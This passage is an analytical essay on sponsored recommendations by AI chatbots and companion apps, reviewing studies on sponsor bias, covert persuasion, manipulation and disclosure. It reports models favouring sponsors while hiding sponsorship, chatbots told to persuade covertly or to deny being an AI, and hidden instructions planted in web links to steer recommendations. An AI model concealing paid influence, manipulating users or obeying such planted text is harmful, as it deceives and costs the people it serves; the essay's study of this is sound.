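Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. In the equation, α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight. The term with β gets more negative as the extra cost takes up more of the user's wealth, so a large β means the model is much less likely to favour the sponsored flight for users who can't afford it. A large γ means the model favours the sponsored flight more strongly when the company earns more from it.

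Almost all the models moderately or strongly favoured the sponsor. Most also responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Wu and colleagues point out that some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 in May. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. A salesman would probably try harder for the larger commission, but its size made little difference to GPT-3.5. The model favoured the sponsors because its prompt pointed it towards them, and the profit motive belonged to the fictional company in the scenario.

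When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average. Oddly, this rose to 32 percent when the user couldn't afford either flight. When the models reasoned before answering, they tended to recommend sponsored options slightly less often to users who seemed poor, but about 17 percentage points more often to users who seemed rich. A human friend might also think that a rich person can afford the expense, but being able to afford a worse deal doesn't give that person a reason to want it.

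Deployers can change much of this through instructions. Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally, and most shifted their recommendations accordingly. The exceptions were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight at rates above 90 percent even when told to put the customer first. Deployers therefore need to test whether an instruction to be loyal to the customer works.

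None of these models was acting as a friend, and booking a flight is more businesslike than complaining about sore feet. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that researchers should study product recommendations through the websites consumers use, because programming interfaces (APIs) may give different answers. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that models differ so much in how they treat sponsors. The tests also had no human customers, unlike the book-buying experiments in Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

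### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. Without any defence, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. They then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| The user's request | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
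|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request that worked best also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the open-weight models. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table alone, so most of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for.

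Even so, one extra sentence from the user reduced sponsored recommendations more than an instruction from the site's owner did. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer reduced them from 45 to 26 percent, while the user's request for a table and the cheapest flight reduced them to zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that schools should teach people to make such requests. This could help someone who is booking a flight. It is less useful to Dana, because people don't usually ask a friend for a neutral comparison table, and she may not realise that she is shopping when she mentions her feet in the middle of a chat.

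Payday loans came up again, with the open-weight models mentioning a lender or such a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The count came from a keyword search, so it included any warnings against the loans, but the researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that warnings added less than 2 percent to the count.

The replication also shows that some of these numbers depend heavily on how the answers are classified. Both teams used a language model for this. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the classifier. The classifications differed even more on whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, so Wu and colleagues' 65 percent average for concealment is a rough figure.

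### A favourite brand that nobody paid for

A bot can favour a brand without any sponsor. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models strongly preferred familiar drug brands to products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following the models' advice would have made the medicines much more expensive.

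On either definition, the deployer has no conflict of interest here, because it gains nothing when a patient buys the familiar brand. The advice is still biased, as a human friend's might be if the only painkiller they could think of was the one from the adverts.

Patients still lose money, so a deployer that knows about the bias should try to correct it. If it leaves the bias in place because it hopes to sell the brand an advertising contract, it has a conflict of interest even before the brand pays it anything.

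### Sellers who go round the deployer

Sellers can also influence a bot without paying its deployer. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, so a seller can write pages for them to find, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The seller, or a firm it has hired, works out which questions people are likely to ask. It then writes text that closely resembles those questions, so that the chatbot's search picks it up, and adds text meant to move the product up in the answer. It may post the text on the seller's own site or spread it over forums such as Reddit. Then it asks the chatbots the same questions repeatedly to see whether the product appears.

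In Wen and colleagues' example, a chatbot tells someone who asks what to do in Los Angeles that the French dip sandwich is a must, because it has picked up several posts written to prompt that recommendation. They don't think writing for chatbots is always harmful, since a shoemaker that publishes clear measurements for chatbots to find helps everyone. But they also cite a Microsoft report of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions to recommend particular companies, and a 2026 incident in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended products that were poor or didn't exist.

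Suppose the shoe company fills the forums with praise from invented nurses, and Sam repeats it to Dana. A human Sam who had read and believed the posts wouldn't have wronged her, because the shoe company would have deceived them both. A deployer that didn't know the posts were fake wouldn't have wronged her either, so Sam isn't a secretly paid bot here in the sense of the six cases.

However, the deployer has less excuse than a human friend for remaining ignorant. It chose to have the bot rely on the open web, it knows an industry exists to exploit this, and it can test the bot's answers on a scale that Sam couldn't. If it finds the invented nurses and does nothing in order to save money, it is putting its own finances ahead of Dana's interest in honest advice. Wen and colleagues want auditors to test how much commercial material affects a chatbot's answers, and want the answers to disclose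 it.

### Should a friendly bot be loyal?

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The client depends on expertise that she can't check, so the adviser must act in her best interests and may not profit at her expense without her consent. Erickson wants the companies behind conversational agents to have a similar duty. When a conflict of interest arose, the company would have to remove it, or the agent would have to disclose it or decline to answer. For instance, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the agent would disclose that funding to a user who asked about business loans. Erickson's suggested test is whether a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised.

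One objection to holding chatbots to a duty of loyalty is that they are only tools. Erickson replies that chatbots give personal advice, which a tool like a hammer does not, and that the duty can rest on the company anyway. Another worry is that a chatbot with a duty to look after people would become overprotective. Erickson would let it answer a question about vapes, with a warning about the risks, but admits that it is hard to say where protection should stop. A ban on secret payments avoids most of this difficulty, because a deployer doesn't need to know what is best for a user to know that a company has paid it to promote a product.

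Deployers can reply, more practically, that chatbots cost money to run and most users of companion apps don't pay, so the money has to come from elsewhere. If a strict duty of loyalty made advertising impossible, people who couldn't afford a subscription might lose a service they valued.

This is a good reason to let deployers earn money from advertising, but it doesn't show that they need to do it secretly, since they can sell labelled adverts. Hidden promotion may also be an expensive way for users to pay for a chatbot. In the flight experiment, as Maier and colleagues describe it, the sponsored ticket cost at least $1,200 and the other at most $700, so a passenger who bought the sponsored one would pay at least $500 extra. With a 10 percent commission, the site would earn $120 on the cheapest sponsored ticket. At Ark's estimate of $0.03 an hour, $500 would pay for more than forty years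 of conversation at an hour a day. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that anyone defending adverts as a way to make AI accessible has to take such losses into account.

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps turn intimacy into a commodity, a problem they consider deeper than advertising. Lonely people use the apps for relief, but the company earns more the longer they stay and the more they depend on the bot, so it can profit from prolonging their loneliness. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Advertising would add to the problem, and they expect companions to start making product recommendations that sound like personal advice. Character.AI, a large companion company, left open the possibility of brand partnerships and embedded content when it sought investors in 2023.

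If they are right, removing the shoe company wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose Dana pays a monthly subscription and her bot never mentions a product. The deployer still has a reason to make it hard for her to leave, and the bot might be slow to suggest that she ring her sister instead. A rule against secret payments wouldn't address this conflict, but Erickson's broader duty would, because it puts the user's interests ahead of keeping her engaged.

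Muldoon and Parke's argument is about incentives. They accept that not every user becomes dependent, and they cite research in which companions reduced loneliness. Many decent services also profit when people come back. A therapist who charges by the session earns more from a patient who never gets better, but most people accept that therapists charge and expect them to say when it is time to stop. A deployer could build a bot that did the same, but it would give up revenue each time the bot did so.

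## Manipulation, influence on purchases and harm

A biased recommendation matters more to Dana if it changes what she buys, and how it changes her mind may matter too. Critics of covert promotion often call it manipulation. Robert Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* that the word is already an accusation in ordinary speech, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and whether it is always wrong. Three accounts of manipulation lead to partly different conclusions about Sam.

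### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking why they chose as they did. Persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when they face an argument or a threat. On this account, deceiving people and playing on their moods without their noticing are both ways of manipulating them.

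The secretly paid bot's influence is certainly covert. Dana could spend an evening thinking about why she bought the shoes and never realise that a sponsor was involved. It is less clear that the deployer has exploited a weakness, because trusting a friendly adviser isn't a flaw in Dana's thinking, and she would be worse off if she trusted nobody. But trust does leave her open to an influence she can't see, and that may be enough to count as a weakness. The deployer is clearly exploiting a weakness if it also times the promotion for when she is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist whose adverts reach people who seem to be depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

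On Noggle's own account, a person manipulates someone by trying to give them a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous, though Iago knows that Othello's wife is faithful. A nervous father who passes on his fear of lifts to his daughter isn't manipulating her, because he sincerely thinks that lifts are dangerous.

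On this view, Sam's tip is manipulative for much the same reason that it is deceptive: it leaves Dana believing that nobody paid for it. The account also covers manipulation through feelings. If Sam seemed hurt whenever Dana ignored a suggestion, she might buy the shoes out of guilt, although she had nothing to feel guilty about. The deployer could object that it wanted only a sale, not a false belief or a misplaced feeling, and would have been just as pleased if Dana had bought the shoes for excellent reasons. That objection works only if a manipulator must want the false belief or misplaced feeling for its own sake, and defenders of this kind of account could reasonably deny that.

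The excuse fails completely on the third account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. A car salesman may know that a customer needs a car and still manipulate him with flattery. A deployer that chooses its bot's wording by sales figures doesn't care whether the wording gives Dana a reason to buy. The remark that many people who stand all day like the shoes gives her a modest reason, but the deployer would replace it with "these would look lovely on you" if that sold more pairs.

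Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, is about to turn thirty and sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her wonder whether she should have children. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's flattery would stop being manipulation when the customer saw through it, even though the salesman had done nothing different. Susser and colleagues can plausibly reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. They can't say the same about Zaire's case, because the adverts worked on her.

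The disagreement matters most for the openly paid bot. If manipulation must be hidden, this bot mostly doesn't count as manipulative, but it does under Klenk's definition if the deployer tunes its wording for sales. Now suppose a deployer secretly takes the shoe company's money but lets the bot mention only facts relevant to Dana's feet. The deployer is hiding an influence and leaving her with a false belief, but probably isn't careless in Klenk's sense.

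In the most likely kind of secretly paid bot, the deployer both hides the sponsor and tunes the wording. Such a bot is manipulative on all three accounts, at least if the hidden-influence view counts trust as a weak point. That doesn't automatically make it wrong. Klenk suspects that parents often manipulate small children without doing wrong, and Susser and colleagues allow that manipulating someone could be justified if it saved her life. Neither justification applies to selling running shoes, so the deployer would need a different one.

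### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can change what people choose. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers with an unbiased adviser would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

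One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the first of these four, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade readers to choose the sponsored books. The third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the fourth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade readers and to hide that it was doing so.

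After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and readers who had noticed nothing scored zero. They could also swap their book for $1 in cash. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship and let them decide again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
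|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuading, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, persuading, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, as the neutral chatbot's figure didn't differ from the search page's by a statistically significant amount. With the instruction to persuade, the neutral chatbot's figure more than doubled. The labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, though they may affect its honesty. The five models didn't differ significantly in any of the groups.

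The chatbot was less persuasive when it had to hide its intent. Sponsored choices fell by about 20 percentage points, though they were still twice what chance would produce. A persuading chatbot normally wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. When hiding its intent, it wrote only 29 more and appealed less often to the reader's personal tastes. But only 14.6 percent of readers then noticed any bias, compared with 22.3 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade them without being told to hide its intent.

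The chatbots rarely made demonstrably false claims about the books they promoted, but they often made impressive claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue, and they were lukewarm about the alternatives. When people chose a sponsored book, the chatbots had more often added warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. The researchers didn't control these tactics, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. But the pattern suggests another way Sam could mislead Dana without making a false claim, by being unenthusiastic about a better pair.

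The experiment is less informative about friendship. Participants spent about eleven minutes on the whole study and had no relationship with the chatbot. They were also choosing a free book that most of them didn't much want. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every group more than 60 percent of participants preferred a dollar to the book. People who care so little which book they get may be easier to steer than people spending their own money. On the other hand, the sponsored books were selected at random, while a real deployer could promote only products that suited the user.

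### Adverts in everyday answers

Unlike the readers, who knew that they were choosing a product, the 179 participants in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) were told that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They used it for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter. For some participants, the chatbot worked products into its answers, choosing them by topic and by what it had inferred about the user. Some of these people also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advert.

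Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as adverts. One participant said it felt as if the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. Keyword searches showed that 27 of the 119 people in these groups asked the chatbot about the products, with questions such as "what is masterclass".

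Participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts. When the researchers later raised the subject of advertising, many called the practice manipulative or intrusive. In a later summary, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

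This is good evidence that people overlook such adverts but weaker evidence that the adverts sell anything, because it relies on what people said about their own decisions. The chatbot also mentioned products nearly eight times in an average conversation, far more than a tactful friend would. Tang and colleagues suggest that less frequent adverts might bother people less and be even harder to spot.

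### Does a long friendship help to sell?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting scams, is the experiment that comes closest to testing friendship. In these scams, criminals befriend people by text message for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. The experiment imitated the befriending stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a person and a bot, spending at least fifteen minutes a day on each. Both partners followed a trust-building plan based on scammers' manuals. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The bot persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers and the human 18 percent.

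Volunteers also rated the bot higher on trust, and one called its company "almost addictive". But with only 22 people, the difference in compliance was about ten volunteers to four. The bot recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties, so they may have been less attentive than a friend or a real scammer.

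Most importantly, the volunteers thought that both partners were human, and the bot had instructions to deny being an AI, whereas Dana knows that Sam is a program. The result suggests that a bot passing for a person can win enough trust in a week to get a small favour. It doesn't show that a bot could do so when the user knows what it is, or that the favour could be a purchase.

A much larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that slow, covert influence is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of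 covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

This is discouraging for a deployer that hopes to change minds with occasional remarks. But it is easier to influence a choice between unfamiliar running shoes than to talk someone out of a political opinion. Salvi's chatbot also spoke while people were choosing, whereas an economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use. If Sam occasionally praised a brand when Dana didn't need shoes, the effect might be as small as the one on political views, but a tip given when her feet hurt is more like the book experiment.

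AI systems can persuade people to part with money in a single conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found them nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. In other experiments in the series, the advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A friendly bot that slips in one sentence about shoes loses most of that advantage, as Salvi's chatbot did when it had to hide its intent.

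A bot that behaves like a friend may not gain trust. In the American sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), participants found chatbots slightly less likable, and had less trust in their competence, when the chatbots behaved like companions. Chatbots that made claims about their relationship with the user did worse on every measure. But people who choose a companion app and keep using it probably react more warmly than people rating one for a study.

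Such reactions can also change over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they talked to a plain chatbot for a month. From the third week, their responses to it became more like their responses to their own companions. The study measured attachment and dependence, but a person can be attached to a chatbot and still ignore its product recommendations.

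Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 cases from a company database in which people had asked AI assistants for buying advice. None of the 47 follow-up messages reported a purchase or committed the user to one, so the conversations don't show whether the users bought the products.

No published experiment seems to have measured what people buy on a bot's advice after they have spent weeks getting to know it, aware that it is a bot. The effect of such rapport on purchases is therefore largely untested, and claims that friendship makes covert promotion irresistible, or that users will see through it, are guesses.

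### A thousand shoppers and a million users

Salvi's results can still give an idea of how many choices a chatbot could change. Out of 1,000 shoppers, about 200 would pick a sponsored book by chance with an unbiased adviser, and about 224 would with the search page. With the chatbot that hid its intent, about 407 would, so it changes about 207 choices compared with chance, or 183 compared with the search page. With the persuading chatbot that didn't have to hide anything, about 612 would, a change of 412 compared with chance, or 388 compared with the search page.

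Suppose a companion app has a million users who each buy one thing a month on its advice, and a sponsored product costs $2 more than the one the user would otherwise have bought. If hidden promotion changes 20.7 percent of these purchases, users pay the extra $2 about 2.5 million times a year, or about $5 million in total. The average user loses about $5 a year and probably never notices.

That figure may be far too high for passing remarks about things people pay for themselves. If the promotion changed only 1 percent of purchases, about the size of the shift in political views, the total would be $240,000 a year, or 24 cents a user. Users are unlikely to complain about 24 cents, but a regulator could reasonably object to a company taking $240,000 from its users in this way.

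A human Sam's betrayal may be worse for each friend, but Sam could hardly do as much total damage as the chatbot's deployer. If Sam had twenty friends and changed their purchases at the higher rate, together they would lose about $100 a year. A few chatbot users also lose far more than the average. For example, a bot with a payday lender among its sponsors could cost one desperate person hundreds of dollars.

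### The satisfied buyer

Many of the people in these calculations would be happy with what they bought. In Salvi's experiment, readers whose chatbot had tried to persuade them kept their books instead of taking the dollar about as often as everyone else. Those who had used any of the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than those who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept their books still wanted them after learning about the sponsorship. A defender of covert promotion could reasonably question whether anyone was harmed.

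The reader's satisfaction is real, but it is weak evidence that she got the best book for her, because she hasn't read the one the chatbot dismissed in a flat sentence. Similarly, Dana can tell that her feet have stopped hurting, but not that another pair would have done the same for $30 less.

About a third of readers kept their books at first, but that share fell by 5 percentage points after the researchers explained the sponsorship, so roughly one in seven of those readers changed their minds. Some of their satisfaction may have depended on not knowing about the sponsorship. But the fall was just as large among readers who had seen labels all along, so the explanation itself, which also revealed the experiment's real purpose, may have put some of them off.

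Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation always harms people, even when it gets them what they want, because it damages the way they make decisions. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. A person whose tastes and habits change for reasons she can't see loses some control over her life, although she may like the results.

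This argument is persuasive about careers and perhaps about furniture, but less so about running shoes. Dana wanted someone else to suggest a pair and would have been glad to think no more about it. She didn't want to express herself through her choice of shoes. A defender can fairly say that a suggestion she asked for doesn't harm her autonomy much.

But Dana did decide whose suggestion to follow, and that decision mattered to her. She might have asked her sister, a shop assistant or a different bot if she had known that the shoe company was paying for Sam's opinion. The deployer withheld that fact, which she needed to make the decision. This version of the argument doesn't depend on shoes being important, and it explains why she could still object after finding out that the shoes were excellent.

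As with the unreliable kitchen scales, Dana can have been wronged without being worse off. The satisfied buyer is a good reason to think that a single tip often does little harm. When the shoes are good and cost no more than competing shoes, the tip may do almost none, and Dana's complaint is then about how the deployer treated her.

### Children and lonely users

The harm is likely to be greater when the user is easier to influence, and a friendly bot is well placed to identify such users. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum put advertising to vulnerable teenagers first among the troubling cases in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Facebook had to infer these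 feelings from posts and pictures, but users may tell a companion bot about them directly, often in answer to its questions.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells Sam that she hates her skin, and Sam recommends a sponsor's face cream. This is clearly hidden influence, because the deployer is secretly using her insecurity. If the cream does nothing for ordinary teenage skin, the recommendation also meets Noggle's condition, because it encourages a worry that the deployer knows is exaggerated. If the deployer has simply found that users buy more when they are ashamed, the deployer is careless in Klenk's sense. Telling her about the payment would end the secrecy, but the bot would still be selling to her because she was ashamed.

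Younger children may not understand that a friendly character can be selling something. A seven-year-old may not know that companies want money, so deployers can't defend the practice by saying that everyone knows this. Klenk's view that parents may manipulate small children doesn't excuse deployers either, because parents are responsible for the child and usually act for her benefit, while a deployer is acting for a sponsor. The studies by Tang and Gressel included only adults, so they don't measure how much more easily a bot would influence children, but the case for keeping covert promotion away from children doesn't depend on the exact figure.

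Loneliness is a different kind of vulnerability. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and found that scammers screen their targets for money and for signs of vulnerability such as loneliness, because befriending someone takes weeks of labour. The company behind a companion app doesn't need to be so selective, since another hour of conversation costs it very little. If lonely people spend the most time with the bot, they will also hear the most recommendations.

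People who rely on a chatbot for company may also have fewer ways to check its recommendations. Dana can ask her sister about the shoes, but a man who talks mainly to his companion app has no one as easy to ask. If he discovered the sponsor, he might keep using the app because he would otherwise lose his main source of company, so his staying wouldn't show that he accepted the arrangement.

Figures from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggest that deployers can't identify vulnerable users by whether a product is called a companion app. Of the chatbot users in the study, 51 percent described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Nearly half of the users who didn't give companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot had still had at least one companion-like conversation. The study covered people who already used chatbots, so these figures don't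 describe the general public.

Lonely adults aren't children, however. A widower may be shrewd about money and able to ignore a bot's recommendations, and he might be insulted if it refused to discuss products with him for his own protection. A narrower rule, that the bot shouldn't promote anything in reply to a confession of distress, whoever the user is, would be easier to defend. A deployer that can recognise such moments well enough to target promotions at them can use the same ability to withhold promotions.

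## Whether disclosure removes the wrong

A deployer that wants to keep its sponsors could have its bot say who is paying. Most of the complaints so far have been about secrecy, so a defender of paid recommendations can argue that telling Dana would put everything right:

1. The only thing wrong with covert promotion is that it gives the listener a false belief about why the product came up.
2. Disclosure removes that belief.
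3. So a disclosed mention is innocent.

The argument is consistent with people's milder reactions when Sam's pay or a referral discount is disclosed. If the first premise is true, a deployer only has to find a disclosure notice that works.

### What a notice changes and what it leaves

When the human Sam says "the shoe company pays me to mention these", Dana learns why the shoes came up. She can be as wary of the tip as she would be of an advert, and check the price elsewhere. If she asks to hear more, she gives a kind of consent, because she knows Sam is being paid. A clear notice from a bot lets her do the same.

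But Dana still likes Sam, so she may feel pressured to buy even though she has no false beliefs, like a guest at an openly advertised Tupperware party. If Sam is openly paid, mentions the shoes once and drops the subject, Sam has done her little or no wrong. But if Sam brings them up every week and looks hurt when she changes the subject, Sam is using the friendship to sell, and the notice doesn't excuse that.

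Even when a bot discloses that it is paid, users may not know how their confidences are used. Dana mentioned her feet because Sam had asked about her day. She can learn from a notice that a shoe company paid for the reply and still not know that the deployer sorts users' complaints and sells the chance to answer them. BzzAgent's volunteers raised a similar problem, because they sent the company reports on how their friends reacted. In *To Tell Or Not To Tell?*, a study of those volunteers, Carl (2006) recommended that disclosure policies cover the market research as well as the volunteer's tie to the company.

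Dependence on a chatbot can weaken a user's consent to promotions, even when they are disclosed. Suppose a user talks to the chatbot every night, and in her eighth month the company introduces sponsors and announces it honestly. She can avoid the promotions only by giving up the conversations and everything the chatbot remembers about her. She may click "accept" just to avoid losing them. She would have been freer to refuse if she had seen the same notice on the first day.

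The first premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is close to true when the listener is a self-possessed adult, the product is decent and fairly priced, and nobody pressures her to buy. If she also sees and understands the disclosure, there is little to object to except bad taste.

### Four versions of the same tip

Where the deployer puts a disclosure notice partly determines how much of the user's false belief the notice removes.

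| Notice | What Dana reads |
|---|---|
| None | "You could try Padwell shoes. Many people who stand all day like them." |
| In the terms of service | The same two sentences. The terms she accepted when she signed up say that replies "may include content from commercial partners". |
| Once, at the start | The same two sentences. Months ago, in its first message, Sam wrote: "Some companies pay for me to mention their products." |
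| In the recommendation | "You could try Padwell shoes. Many people who stand all day like them. Padwell pays the company that runs me to suggest them." |

Without a notice, Dana can reasonably believe that Sam suggested Padwell because of her feet and that nobody paid for it.

She can reasonably believe the same after accepting the terms of service, if she hasn't read them. The deployer can say that she agreed, but it knows that few people read such terms. Even a careful reader would learn little, because "may include" would also be true of a bot with no sponsors. Financial firms use similar wording. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab that the firm, its staff or its clients "may have" positions in the companies its research mentions.

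Cain also describes an experiment that included a vague warning of this kind. He and a colleague showed 112 students suggested answers that were 50 percent too high or too low, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. One group read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and another that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The students' answers moved towards the suggestions, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference. This is discouraging for clear notices as well as vague ones, but every student received some warning, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none.

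After a one-time notice, Dana knows that some of Sam's tips are paid but not which. She could reasonably suspect every product Sam names, as Jason Desjardins's friend did. She may also have forgotten a notice she read months ago. ActiveBuddy's users had, at best, this kind of notice. The main advantage of a one-time notice is that it comes before Dana has grown attached to Sam. It also gives her a reason to ask about a particular tip, which helps if Sam answers honestly.

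She learns about the payment from the notice in the recommendation, when she needs to know. If the deployer marks every paid tip this way, she can also reasonably believe that Sam's unmarked tips are unpaid. She still can't tell whether Sam would have named Padwell without the money, or whether a cheaper pair would do. A label on one sentence also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is unbiased. Clearly labelled drug adverts still swayed the recommendations of some models that had them in their input.

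Only this last version comes close to making the second premise true. A deployer could also give Dana a notice on the first day, so that she would know what she was joining as well as what she was reading.

### What disclosure does to the adviser

The defender assumes that disclosure doesn't change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that it can make the advice worse.

The researchers asked 147 students to value six jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote a suggested value for an estimator. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid the other advisers more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the cases with this second arrangement, they disclosed it to the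 estimator in large bold type under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The dissertation gives these results:

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
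| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated most when the estimator knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. The estimators seemed to discount the advice a little more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated suggestions happened to offset this. But individual guesses were more often far off, and the estimators earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden. The difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the difference in error was clearer.

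Cain accepted that the undervalued jars were a weakness, and reported a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had disclosed one about $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

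The researchers offer two explanations, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. In moral licensing, an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report stronger evidence for moral licensing. In a follow-up, people judged it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if a disclosure came first. In another follow-up, which tested for strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased for fear of seeming too obvious.

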